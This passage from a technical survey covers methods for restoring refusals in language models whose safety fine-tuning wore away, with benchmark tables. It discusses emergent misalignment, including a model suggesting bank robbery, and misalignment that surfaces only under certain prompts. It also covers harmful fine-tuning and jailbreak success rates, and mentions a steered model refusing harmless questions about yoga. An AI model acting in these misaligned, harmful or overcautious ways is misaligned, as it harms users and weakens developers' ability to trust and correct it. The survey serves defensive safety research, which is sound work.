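| OpenThinker-7B | Circuit Breaker | 41% | 27% | 85% | 73% |
| OpenThinker-7B | SafeChain | 9% | 8% | 79% | 69% |
| OpenThinker-7B | SafeReAct | 0% | 0% | 91% | 76% |
| R1-14B | None | 23% | 21% | 94% | 85% |
| R1-14B | Circuit Breaker | 17% | 20% | 86% | 82% |
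| R1-14B | SafeChain | 7% | 7% | 81% | 75% |
| R1-14B | SafeReAct | 0% | 1% | 94% | 84% |

SafeReAct reduced every harmful rate in the table to 0% or 1% and lowered maths accuracy by at most two points. Circuit Breaker worked on R1-8B, which is built on Llama, but did little for the three models built on Qwen and made R1-7B worse on AdvBench. SafeChain helped all four models, although R1-8B still gave harmful answers to 27% of the JailbreakBench requests. SafeChain also lowered GSM8K accuracy by between 13 and 25 points.

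The losses under SafeChain contradict what Jiang and colleagues reported about their data set. Li and colleagues ran SafeChain with their own settings, so some of the damage may come from those settings rather than the data. The table is good evidence that SafeReAct works on these tests, but weaker evidence of how well SafeChain can work when Jiang and colleagues tune it.

### Medical, financial and larger models

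The same procedure also worked on models trained for other purposes. On a Llama-3-8B model trained on the UltraMedical data, SafeReAct lowered the harmful rate on JailbreakBench from 66% to 6%, while accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, fell from 77% to 74%. On a financial model built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the harmful rate fell from 47% to 3% on JailbreakBench and from 16% to 2% on AdvBench. The harmful rate also fell from 23% to 2% for QwQ-32B and from 27% to 3% for R1-32B. Li and colleagues did not report financial accuracy for the finance model or maths accuracy for the two 32B models, so the evidence that models keep their skills comes only from the four reasoning models and the medical one.

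They also checked for over-refusal with the harmless prompts in XSTest, which resemble harmful ones. The repaired models refused 3% or 4% of them, compared with 2% or 3% before. The results come from single runs without error bars, and the requests were mostly undisguised.

SafeReAct worked about equally well whether or not a model had a safety-trained parent. OpenThinker-7B had one, whereas Jiang and colleagues list the parents of R1-8B, R1-7B and R1-14B as base or maths models, not chat models. If SafeReAct only restored refusals learned in earlier training, it should have helped OpenThinker-7B more than the others, but it did not. The distilled models may have picked up refusals from R1's answers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the parent's safety training. Still, SafeReAct's success does not seem to depend on earlier safety training, although its name suggests that it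 does.

### Why a model's own activations may be a better target

Li and colleagues think SafeReAct does better because the target already exists inside the model. The pruned copy is the same model with some weights removed, so matching it should require a smaller change than imitating text from elsewhere. They also suspect that training on SafeChain's long answers, which are in an unfamiliar style, disrupts the reasoning a model has already learned. They offer a similar explanation for Circuit Breaker's failures, suggesting that R1-8B writes more like the answers in Circuit Breaker's data set than the Qwen models do.

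A measurement they took during training gives some support for this. The activations of a distilled model started out unlike those of its pruned copy, and as they became more similar, the harmful rate fell. This shows that the optimisation worked as intended, but not that the pruned copy was the best target. No experiment changed only the target. The three methods also differ in their data and losses, and SafeChain's adapters cover more of the model.

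The suffix resembles Self-Remind, the prompt that asks a model to answer responsibly, so SafeReAct may work partly by training the effect of a safety prompt into the weights. Self-Remind alone restored far fewer refusals and reduced maths accuracy more, so SafeReAct clearly does something else as well. Training with the suffix but without the pruning would show how much each contributes.

### Repairs with few written examples

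Other experiments suggest that written refusals can also work if there are few of them. *R1-ACT* (2025) describes a method that fine-tunes reasoning models on a small set of reasoning chains meant to activate safety knowledge the models already have. Training an 8-billion-parameter model took 90 minutes on one RTX A6000, a workstation GPU.

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) drew just ten examples from each of three safety data sets, including R1-ACT's. Ten were enough to make reasoning models refuse, and more examples of the same pattern added little. However, on XSTest the models kept repeating stock phrases from the training examples, such as "I should not answer this question", which the paper calls surface-level safety.

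### Repairing a model with one example

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, reduced the training set to a single request and refusal. They collected 256 harmful instructions from 11 categories, had Llama-2-7B-Chat write a refusal for each, and searched for the example that would repair a model best. The search minimises

KL(π₀ ‖ π_w) on harmful requests + KL(π* ‖ π_w) on task requests + λ‖w‖².

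Here w is a list of zeros and ones that marks the selected examples, π₀ is the original safety-trained model, π* is the fine-tuned model, and π_w is the fine-tuned model after further training on the selected examples. KL divergence measures how much two models differ in the probabilities they give to possible outputs, and it is zero when those probabilities are identical. The first term favours examples that make the model respond to harmful requests as the original did, and the second favours examples that preserve the skill it gained from fine-tuning. The last term, weighted by λ, keeps the search stable. The optimisation is bi-level because evaluating any selection requires training the model on it, which is itself an optimisation problem.

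The winning example pairs a question about how to bypass system security checks with a short refusal and a reminder to follow security guidelines. Zhang and colleagues trained each damaged model on it for ten epochs, which took one or two minutes of GPU time. They used the same example for every model, so another developer could reuse it without repeating the search.

The table shows attack success rates on the 330 instructions that Qi and colleagues had used, before and after the repair.

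| Fine-tuning data | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.5% | 23.6% | 12.1% |
| 100 harmful examples | 95.5% → 0.0% | 98.5% → 16.4% | 98.8% → 10.0% |
| Database queries | 18.5% → 0.0% | 34.5% → 17.0% | 27.0% → 9.7% |
| Maths problems | 7.6% → 0.0% | 29.4% → 16.4% | 14.5% → 9.1% |
| Dialogue summaries | 30.9% → 0.0% | 45.2% → 18.5% | 33.9% → 10.3% |

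Scores on the three harmless tasks changed by at most 0.3 points. The repair also worked after training on 1,000 harmful examples, and after an attack that had taught the models a harmful answer to the same question used in the repair example. OpenAI's fine-tuning service requires at least ten examples, so the researchers used ten for GPT-4.1. The repair reduced its attack success rate from 12.4% to 0% when the model had been trained on database queries, and from 96.4% to 0% when it had been trained on harmful examples.

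The paper describes this as full recovery, which is accurate only relative to where each model started, since Mistral still answered about one harmful request in six after the repair. The results still give some support to the idea of dormant refusals. If the example had only taught a new habit of refusing, there would be little reason to expect each model to end up slightly below its own original rate.

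The wording of the repaired refusals, however, suggests that the model was at least partly imitating the training example used in the repair. When asked for bomb-making instructions, the original Llama model refused and explained that making such a device is illegal and dangerous. After the repair, it refused in a few words and told the user to follow safety guidelines, much as the training example does.

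The choice of example also matters. On a Llama-2 model that answered 95.2% of harmful requests, each of three general refusals, used alone, cut the rate to between 0% and 0.3%. A refusal about malware left it at 16.4%, and one about personal financial advice at 15.2%. Adding more examples hardly improved safety and lowered accuracy on database queries, so Zhang and colleagues advise using only one.

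### Why one example might be enough

Zhang and colleagues explain the result through the gradient, the change to the weights that a training example calls for. They applied singular value decomposition to the gradient of a refusal and computed how much of it lies in its k largest directions:

CER(k) = (σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + … + σᵣ²),

where the σ values are the sizes of the r directions, from largest to smallest. If there were three directions of sizes 3, 1 and 1, the first would account for 9/11, or 82%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the top 20 directions accounted for 92% of the gradient, and in Qwen2.5-7B for 95%. The main directions were also nearly opposite to those of harmful training. A single refusal would then push the weights back along much the same path that the harmful examples had pushed them.

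This concentration is partly due to the length of the text. Each token contributes at most one direction to the gradient of a weight matrix, so a text of 40 tokens cannot produce more than 40 directions, whatever its subject. The overlap between gradients is more informative. The gradient of one general refusal overlapped strongly with the average gradient of the whole pool, scoring 0.85 to 0.94 on a scale where 1 is complete overlap, so different refusals seem to require similar weight changes. We would still need the same comparison with harmless examples to know whether these directions are specific to refusal, and Ponkshe and colleagues' results suggest that they may not be.

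In a direct test, the researchers skipped training and added only the top directions of the refusal gradient to the weights. About 20 directions were enough to restore the model's earlier level of safety. When the change was less than 0.8 times the standard size, the model still gave many harmful answers, and above 1.2 times, it began refusing ordinary requests.

They also proved that the number of training steps needed need not grow with the size of the model. Under their assumptions, reaching an error of ε takes on the order of

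r · (ℓ/μ) · log((L₀ − L*)/ε)

steps. In this formula r is the effective number of directions in which the loss curves, ℓ is the steepest curvature, μ describes how reliably the gradient leads downhill, and L₀ and L* are the starting and lowest possible losses. The number of parameters does not appear. In experiments, Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters all converged within ten epochs. However, the theorem concerns only how fast the model learns the training example. It does not explain why learning to refuse one question about security checks should make a model refuse requests about fraud or violence, and for that the evidence is the overlap between gradients.

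### Emergent misalignment and re-alignment

Fine-tuning can damage much more than refusals. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious responses to questions unrelated to code, an effect they named emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI by training models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, the version trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

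The OpenAI team found that the damage was easy to reverse. They took the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it further on correct examples, four at a time, while measuring the share of malicious or unethical answers to 44 test questions. After 35 steps, the share was 0.1% for the model trained on secure code, due to a single ambiguous answer, and 0.5% for the one trained on correct health advice. OpenAI's summary, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), reports a return to 0% after 30 steps, or 120 examples. The team called this recovery emergent re-alignment.

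Like one-example patching, this method avoids full retraining because it needs very little data, and none of that data has to be about safety. Training on correct health advice suppressed malicious answers on unrelated subjects, even though the advice contains nothing about refusing or robbing banks. This repair fits the previous section's definition of dormant behaviour more closely than one that uses examples of refusals.

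Wang and colleagues explain both the misalignment and its reversal with what they call personas. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, including toxic ones. Training on bad answers strengthens an internal feature associated with toxic characters, and training on good answers weakens it again. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, found that the harmful training also weakens other features, and that strengthening some of them also re-aligns the model.

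After 180 steps of re-alignment, some kinds of misaligned behaviour had not returned to their original level. The model repaired with health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Training in another domain seems to suppress the broad misalignment but leave more of the original bad behaviour in place. Wang and colleagues caution that their results apply to this type of misalignment and do not show that light fine-tuning can fix others.

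These results apply only indirectly to lost refusals, because most of the test questions are harmless ones that a misaligned model answers badly. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) also gave misaligned models a standard set of harmful requests and saw no strong effect on those requests.

### How well re-alignment holds up

Rao and colleagues raise a more serious doubt about how quick the recovery is. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The model seemed to recover after only 40 safe examples and then to resist the second round of bad training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and the recovered model could become misaligned again.

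This result shows that a brief repair can appear to change a model's values when the model has mostly learned a different style of answer. The evidence comes from one model and mainly one data set, and it does not establish that the OpenAI result has the same cause. The same check would be useful for one-example patching, where the refusal is short and distinctive.

Misalignment can also persist in contexts that standard tests don't cover. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. After all 10,000, the model gave misaligned answers to at most about 0.1% of ordinary test questions. With a system prompt to format its answers as Python strings, which resembled the original coding data, the rate was 0.41%, compared with 0% for GPT-4o without fine-tuning under the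 same prompt.

A rate of 0.41% is low, and the extra training removed most of the problem. The gap between ordinary questions and those with the coding prompt was far larger when Dubiński and colleagues mixed good and bad data in a single training run. With 90% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions but to 25% of those with the prompt. A developer who tests a repaired model only with ordinary questions could therefore miss most of the remaining misaligned behavior, and should also test it with prompts that resemble the data that caused the damage.

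Developers who control the original fine-tuning may be able to avoid the repair by stopping training early. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), models learn the narrow task before they become broadly misaligned. A model trained on insecure code was misaligned after 40 steps, but stopping at step 8 preserved both its alignment and its performance on the task. Where misalignment began before the task was fully learned, stopping after 75% to 87% of the progress on the task still produced an aligned model.

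## Restoring refusals by adding or copying weights

A developer with the right reference models can restore a fine-tuned model's refusals by editing its weights, without running an optimiser. The developer needs an aligned reference model, meaning a version of the same model with its refusals intact, and usually also a version without safety training. Some methods require training one of these references first, but the developer can then reuse it for other repairs.

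### Adding a safety vector

The simplest repair is

θ_repaired = θ_fine-tuned + α(θ_aligned − θ_base),

where θ_aligned stands for the weights of the safety-trained model and θ_base for those of the same model without that training. Their difference is the safety vector, and α sets how much of it to add. Here is an invented example with two weights.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.20 | −0.50 |
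| Aligned model | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| Safety vector (aligned minus base) | +0.30 | +0.40 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Change made by fine-tuning | −0.15 | +0.30 |
| Repaired, α = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Repaired, α = 1 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

With α = 0.5, weight 1 returns exactly to its aligned value. Fine-tuning had already moved weight 2 in the same direction as the safety vector, and the repair pushes it further. If the new skill depends on weight 2, this may damage the skill for no benefit. With α = 1, both weights end up past their aligned values.

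Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024) introduced this repair in *LANGUAGE MODELS ARE HOMER SIMPSON!* and called it RESTA, short for restoring safety through task arithmetic. They treat fine-tuning as a useful change plus an unwanted step of size λ against the safety vector. Adding α times the vector leaves an error of (λ − α) times the vector, so the repair is exact only when α equals λ. Since λ is unknown, they set α to 0.5 for every task.

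The difference between an aligned model and its base model also reflects everything else the developer taught it, such as how to follow instructions. To isolate safety, Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat to answer 100 harmful questions, then subtracted the unsafe copy's weights from the original's. They also tested RESTA with DARE, which sets a random 30% of the fine-tuning changes to zero and multiplies the rest by about 1.43 to compensate.

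The repaired models had been fine-tuned on code, maths, and instructions in Chinese, Hindi and English. On three existing benchmarks, the repair cut the average harmful rate from 18.6% to 5.1% for models fine-tuned with LoRA and from 9.2% to 1.5% for fully fine-tuned models. It also reduced task performance by an average of 2.41% and 0.47% respectively. The repair was weaker in other languages. On harmful questions in Vietnamese, it cut the average harmful rate of two LoRA models from 53.6% to 27.4%, still well above the original Llama model's 10.2%.

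### Changing only part of the update

RESTA adds the vector to every weight, including those that hold the new skill. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, instead changed only the LoRA updates that pointed away from the direction of alignment. For each weight matrix, they computed V = W_aligned − W_base and projected the update ΔW onto it:

ΔW_projected = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ ΔW.

The projection keeps only the part of the update that lies along V. If we treat the two weights in the example as a single column, the update (−0.15, 0.30) becomes (0.09, 0.12), which points the same way as the safety vector. The cosine similarity between the original and projected updates is 0.45. Safe LoRA uses the projected update only where this similarity falls below a chosen threshold, and keeps the original update for the other matrices.

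Hsu and colleagues used a faster formula by default, VVᵀΔW/‖V‖, where ‖V‖ measures the overall size of V. It is about 250 times quicker to prepare, but it changes the length of the update. In the example, it gives (0.045, 0.06), which is half as long as the exact projection. A smaller V would shrink the update further.

They tested the method on a Llama-2-7B-Chat model trained on dialogue summaries mixed with 100 harmful examples. Projecting seven of the 64 adapted weight matrices lowered the attack success rate from 45.5% to 8.8%, while the summary score fell from 50.7% to 49.8%. For a model trained on Alpaca, projection lowered the attack success rate from 86.7% to 6.7%. Any response without a typical refusal phrase counts as a success, so these rates probably exaggerate the harm. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the Alpaca model's responses at an average of only 2.25 out of 5 before projection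 and 1.09 after it.

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff*, selected individual weights instead of whole matrices. Their method, IRR, looks for fine-tuning changes whose sign opposes the safety vector. In the example, it would mark the change to weight 1 (−0.15 against +0.30) and ignore weight 2. It then keeps only the marked weights that matter most for refusals, using the score

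F = average of (∂ log p(refusal | harmful request) / ∂θ)².

A weight scores high if a small change to it would strongly affect the probability of a refusal. IRR resets the selected weights to their aligned values, so weight 1 returns to 0.50. Resetting weights can harm the new skill, so IRR also adjusts the remaining fine-tuning changes. It uses a formula from pruning research that estimates how the other weights should change to make up for a removed one.

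The method needs the aligned model, a copy of it trained on 1,000 harmful questions and answers, and examples of refusals. Wu and colleagues compared it with the two earlier methods on fully fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat models. The table gives average success rates for five kinds of jailbreak attack and accuracy on the task each model had learned.

| Repair | Attack success, maths model | Maths accuracy | Attack success, code model | Code accuracy |
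|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8% | 43.1% | 72.6% | 19.0% |
| RESTA | 23.0% | 41.9% | 21.4% | 14.9% |
| Safe LoRA | 17.1% | 22.6% | 20.7% | 11.9% |
| IRR | 20.4% | 42.9% | 18.9% | 19.0% |

The original model's attack success rate was 17.0%, so all three methods recovered most of the lost safety. Safe LoRA seems to have done this by undoing the fine-tuning. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' tests, Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 22.7% in maths and 11.6% in code before any fine-tuning, almost the same as the models repaired with Safe LoRA. IRR kept nearly all of both skills.

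### Merging selected layers

SafeMERGE uses Safe LoRA's similarity test but repairs the layers that fail it differently. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, blended each of these layers with the same layer from a safe model:

ΔW_merged = αΔW_fine-tuned + (1 − α)ΔW_safe.

Here α is the share of the fine-tuned model's update that is kept, so α = 0.7 combines 70% of that update with 30% of the safe model's. To make the safe model, they fine-tuned the aligned model on up to 2,500 of Bianchi and colleagues' safety examples. The safe model has to be trained only once for each aligned model, and the merging can run on a CPU.

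The table shows their results for models trained on GSM8K. The first number in each cell is the harmful rate on the DirectHarm benchmark, and the second is maths accuracy.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | RESTA | Safe LoRA | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.0% / 22.7% | 27.8% / 27.4% | 7.5% / 24.9% | 10.2% / 26.2% | 7.5% / 27.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.3% / 73.8% | 28.3% / 78.2% | 11.9% / 74.2% | 15.1% / 77.9% | 8.8% / 78.5% |
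| Qwen-2-7B | 18.2% / 58.4% | 25.3% / 70.1% | 18.8% / 60.7% | 22.3% / 74.4% | 8.2% / 72.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 14.2% / 54.6% | 22.1% / 77.0% | 18.3% / 56.3% | 19.4% / 78.1% | 10.1% / 78.4% |

SafeMERGE made three of the four models safer than they were before fine-tuning, while keeping nearly all of their maths skill or slightly improving it. Its reference model had received extra safety training, so some of the models' refusals were probably new rather than restored. RESTA and Safe LoRA had no such model, which gives SafeMERGE an advantage in the comparison.

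The choice of layers strongly affected the results. When Djuhera and colleagues chose layers by how far the weights had moved, ignoring direction, the Llama-3.1 model's maths accuracy fell to 42.1% and its harmful rate fell only to 17.4%. A similarity threshold between 0.6 and 0.8 generally worked best. The similarity test is useful in practice, even though Ponkshe and colleagues found that the directions it uses are not specific to safety.

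### Editing individual neurons

Replacing part of a layer may preserve more of the new skill. Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLSR*, began by exaggerating the aligned model's safety training. They took one adapter trained on example answers (W₀) and another trained on human preferences (W_a), and extended the line from the first through the second:

W_e = (1 + β)W_a − βW₀.

With β = 0.5, a weight that is 0.4 in W₀ and 0.6 in W_a becomes 0.7 in the stronger reference model. NLSR then finds the 20% of adapter weights in this model that contribute most to safe answers, which Yi and colleagues call safety-critical neurons. It compares them with the same weights in the fine-tuned model, layer by layer. It is more likely to replace the damaged weights with those from the reference model in the layers that differ most. It leaves the other weights unchanged.

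The NLSR tests used Llama-3-8B models fine-tuned to classify film reviews, with harmful examples making up 1% to 30% of the data. NLSR lowered the average harmful rate from 61.1% to 22.8%, and accuracy stayed at about 95%. Safe LoRA lowered the harmful rate to 53.1%. NLSR's effect depended on how the model had first learned to refuse. With 5% harmful data, the rate fell from 56.6% to 20.4% for a model aligned by direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. For a model aligned only on example answers, it fell from 53.3% to 46.6%.

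Yi and colleagues attribute the gap to the weaker safety training. Another possible reason is that extending the line requires two different adapters, and a model aligned only on example answers may not provide a stronger second one. Every training set contained harmful examples, so the experiments do not show how well NLSR repairs damage from harmless data alone.

MSCP, described in *Multi-Level Safety Continual Projection for Fine-Tuned Large Language Models without Retraining* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), combines Safe LoRA's projection with a search for individual neurons. The researchers ran the model on 100 harmful requests with safe answers and 100 harmless ones, then scored each neuron by multiplying the sum of its weights by its average activation. MSCP projects only the adapter weights of the neurons that score highest on the harmful requests and don't also score highly on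 the harmless ones. The method selects more neurons about a third of the way through the model, where aligned and base models begin to respond differently to harmful requests.

In models fine-tuned on Alpaca, the method edited 5.4% of a Llama model's parameters and 4.7% of a Qwen model's. The Llama model's average harmfulness score, rated by GPT-4o from 1 to 10, fell from 2.94 to 1.02, and the share of its responses without a refusal phrase fell from 55% to 14%. The method restored refusals much less completely after maths training. The harmfulness score fell from 3.95 to 1.94, but the share of responses without a refusal phrase fell only from 58% to 45%. Maths accuracy fell by one percentage point, to 53.2%. Each safety test used only 100 prompts.

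Han and colleagues also applied the method in rounds, adding neurons for new kinds of harm and never projecting the same neuron twice. A round for terrorism changed only 0.75% of the parameters. On privacy requests, the share of responses without a refusal phrase fell from 34% to 14% after the first round but was back at 36% after the last. However, GPT-4o's harmfulness score for the same requests fell from 2.36 to 1.27 over the four rounds, so it is unclear whether the later rounds undid the repair.

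### Getting a cleaner safety vector from a harmful model

*ENCHTABLE* (Wu, Li and colleagues, November 2025) develops RESTA's idea of making a model unsafe to find the safety vector. The method starts with a surrogate, an aligned model with the same architecture as the one that needs repair. It trains the surrogate on harmful questions and answers, then subtracts the resulting weights from the original ones to get the vector. Developers can reuse the vector for other models with that architecture, but someone could also misuse the unsafe surrogate.

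During this training, EnchTable treats the model's output as a straight-line function of its weights:

f(x; θ*) ≈ f(x; θ) + (θ* − θ) · ∇f(x; θ).

Here θ stands for the surrogate's starting weights, θ* for its weights after harmful training, and ∇f for how quickly the output changes with each weight. Under this approximation, the effects of two weight changes add up. A safety vector learned this way should therefore interfere less with changes another developer made for maths or medicine.

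EnchTable then sets the strength of the repair by comparing the sizes of the two changes:

α = β · ‖Δ_task‖ / ‖Δ_safety‖.

The default for β is 0.1. If the task change has size 20 and the safety vector has size 4, α is 0.1 × 20/4 = 0.5. Within each layer, the method multiplies the safety vector by e^(−s), where s measures how much the main directions of the two changes overlap. A layer with no overlap receives the full vector, and a layer with s = 1 receives 37% of it.

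The next table gives results for three published models based on Llama-3-8B, with EnchTable editing only the feed-forward blocks. Each cell shows the average harmful rate on four benchmarks, followed by the share of correct answers on the model's own task.

| Repair | Code model | Maths model | Medical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.2% / 67.4% | 47.1% / 59.7% | 8.3% / 73.7% |
| RESTA | 2.0% / 61.6% | 4.2% / 44.3% | 23.3% / 61.7% |
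| Safe LoRA | 4.8% / 53.7% | 57.6% / 3.0% | 4.8% / 56.9% |
| EnchTable | 1.9% / 64.4% | 0.6% / 59.6% | 0.2% / 73.8% |

RESTA made the medical model less safe. Safe LoRA made the maths model less safe, and the model also lost most of its skill. EnchTable avoided both failures, but on a Qwen coding model its harmful rate was only slightly lower than RESTA's, at 5.4% against 5.6%. On a LoRA-trained Llama model, Safe LoRA did better, at 2.7% against EnchTable's 5.1%. A Mistral model still answered 15.0% of harmful requests after EnchTable's repair, down from 64.8%. In jailbreak tests on the code and maths models, an attack that misrepresents the purpose of a request still succeeded 25% to 45% of the time.

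Wu, Li and colleagues also tested which parts of the method mattered, using a version that edits only the attention layers of the code model. The complete method gave a harmful rate of 2.9%. Replacing the straight-line version of harmful training with ordinary harmful training raised the rate to 63.7%. Removing the scaling raised it to 80.6% and left the coding scores identical to those of the unrepaired model, which suggests that the unscaled vector was too small to have any effect.

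EnchTable is also meant for models that developers fine-tuned directly from a base model, where the vector may add refusals instead of restoring them.

### Why the strength of the repair matters

Seth and colleagues compared several of these repairs on the Llama-3.2-3B clinical assistant described earlier. In one run, adding the safety vector at full strength lowered the model's refusal rate from 57.5% to 13.5%. Its accuracy on the medical exam benchmark also fell to 20.7%, below the score of about 25% expected from guessing among four options.

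Adding the safety weights probably removed refusals because it changed the model so much that it no longer produced sensible text of any kind. SafeTune's example configuration file sets α to 1.0, so a developer who copied it without testing could make the same mistake.

Seth and colleagues then tuned the strength of each method separately. In the table, "Safety vector" is the basic method of adding the vector, and "SafeMerge" is the library's version of SafeMERGE.

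| Model or repair | HarmBench refusals | AdvBench refusals | Medical accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 87.0% | 96.0% | 52.5% | – |
| After fine-tuning | 57.5% | 81.5% | 50.6% | – |
| Safety vector, α = 0.2 | 72.0% | 86.5% | 50.0% | 2.9 s |
| RESTA, α = 0.3 | 60.0% | 76.5% | 46.5% | 16.6 s |
| SafeMerge, threshold 0.95 | 72.0% | 92.0% | 53.1% | 4.3 s |

SafeMerge gave the best balance of medical accuracy and refusals, but it recovered only about half of the lost refusals on HarmBench. RESTA lowered both medical accuracy and refusals on AdvBench. When one user asked how a nurse could take controlled drugs from a dispensing cabinet without leaving a record, the fine-tuned model repeated a stock sentence about regulations, while the model repaired with SafeMerge refused directly. SafeMerge improved the responses to some but not all of the 18 requests that Seth and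 colleagues examined individually.

The right value of α depends on the length of the safety vector as well as the damage. On a Llama-2 model trained on Chinese instructions, Bhardwaj and colleagues found little loss of skill up to α = 1. In the clinical model, 0.2 was enough and full strength was disastrous. EnchTable's scaling accounts for the vector's length, but a developer still has to choose β. On the code model, the harmful rate was lowest when β was about 0.12 and rose again at higher values. A developer should therefore try several strengths and measure both refusals and the model's new skill at each one.

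### When no compatible reference exists

Subtracting one model's weights from another's makes sense only if each weight has the same role in both. The models need the same architecture, but even then, two models that started from different random weights can store the same ability in different places. In practice, the reference models and the damaged model should all come from the same pretrained model.

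Safe LoRA requires only the base and chat versions of a model, and some developers publish both. Other methods require additional models or weights. SafeMERGE needs a model with extra safety training, NLSR uses adapters from the original alignment, and EnchTable needs both the pretrained model and an aligned surrogate. Bhardwaj and colleagues left open whether a safety vector from one language model would work in another.

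A reference model can also be compatible but poorly aligned. Hsu and colleagues had to project about 35% of the adapted matrices in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, compared with 11% in Llama-2-7B-Chat, and attribute the higher share to Llama-3's weaker alignment. The distilled reasoning models discussed earlier may have no safety-trained direct ancestor.

Without suitable references, the developer has to use some training or change the model's behaviour while it runs. In *SLDR*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a small adapter on only two layers, using 100 harmful requests with safe answers, and switched it on only for requests that looked malicious. This avoids copying weights, but it still requires a copy of the original aligned model, because they chose the two layers by testing that model before fine-tuning. Someone who downloads a specialised model with no record of its parent may not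 have that copy.

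## Restoring refusals by strengthening one internal direction

A developer can also restore refusals with a single vector, the refusal direction, instead of the full weights of a reference model. The developer measures this direction in a model's activations, then edits the weights to strengthen it. One method, ROSI, can take the direction from the model that needs repair, so it requires no reference model. Another, SPECTRA, takes it from the model as it was before fine-tuning.

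### How to compute a refusal direction

The standard recipe comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran chat models on 128 harmful instructions, from sets such as AdvBench and HarmBench, and on 128 harmless ones from Alpaca. At every layer, they recorded the residual stream at the tokens just after the instruction. These tokens are fixed template text that closes the user's turn and opens the assistant's. For each layer and token position, the candidate direction is

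r = μ_harmful − μ_harmless,

where each μ is the average activation over one set of instructions. If activations had only two numbers, with averages of (3, 1) on harmful instructions and (1, 1) on harmless ones, r would be (2, 0). Dividing by its length gives the unit vector (1, 0), which keeps the direction and drops the size.

A model with 32 layers and five template tokens has 160 candidate directions. Arditi and colleagues tested each one on 32 more harmful instructions and 32 more harmless ones. They chose the candidate whose removal left the fewest refusals of harmful instructions, subject to three conditions. Adding the candidate had to make the model refuse harmless instructions, removing it had to barely change the model's predictions on harmless prompts (a KL divergence below 0.1), and it had to come from the first 80% of the layers. This rule selects the layer where the direction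 most affects refusals, which may not be the layer where harmful and harmless activations are furthest apart.

Arditi and colleagues found a direction that controls refusal in all 13 chat models they tested, which ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. When they added it to the activations of Gemma 7B, the model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. A repair that adds the direction on every request would therefore make the model refuse harmless requests.

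Like the probes discussed earlier, the difference of means can mix the signal for recognizing harm with the signal for refusing. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that these signals are nearly at right angles in the reasoning model GPT-OSS, with a cosine similarity of 0.16. In the multilingual model studied in *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), the harm signal peaks in the middle layers, while the change that accompanies refusal grows towards the late layers. A direction from a middle layer may therefore work by strengthening the model's signal that a request is harmful. The selection tests confirm that a direction affects refusals, but they do not show how it does so.

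### Writing the direction into the weights

ROSI, short for rank-one safety injection, makes the change permanent. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, extracted a unit direction ŝ from 50 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions. They then changed every matrix W that writes to the residual stream:

W′ = W + α ŝ w̄ᵀ.

Here α sets the strength of the edit and w̄ is the average of the rows of W. For an input x, the output changes from Wx to Wx + α(w̄ᵀx)ŝ, where w̄ᵀx is the average of the entries of Wx. For example, if ŝ = (1, 0) and α = 0.1, an output of (2, 4), whose average is 3, becomes (2.3, 4).

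The formula does not depend directly on whether a request is harmful, and it can push an output away from refusal. For example, an output of (2, −4) has an average of −1, so the same edit changes it to (1.9, −4). Abu Shairah and colleagues justify the formula only by its effect on an average input, so the case for ROSI depends on experiments.

In those experiments, ROSI worked well on nine chat models with ordinary safety training. Yi-6B refused 99.5% of 550 harmful instructions, up from 81.3%, and Llama-3.2-1B refused 92.7%, up from 79.5%. Compliance with harmless instructions fell by less than two percentage points in most models, but by 7.2 points in the smallest, Qwen2.5-0.5B. ROSI also helped against disguised requests, though less completely. On WildJailbreak, the attack success rate fell from 89.4% to 44.6% for Yi-6B and from 90.7% to 36.7% for Qwen2.5-7B.

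The method needs very little data. With a direction from one pair of instructions, Qwen2.5-3B's refusal rate rose from 89.8% to 99.1%. The direction can also come from a different model if the two models' activations have the same length, and it can work better than the model's own. The success rate of WildJailbreak attacks on Qwen2.5-14B fell from 81.2% to 43.9% with the model's own direction, and to 34.5% with one from the 32-billion-parameter version.

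### Uncensored models as a test of reactivation

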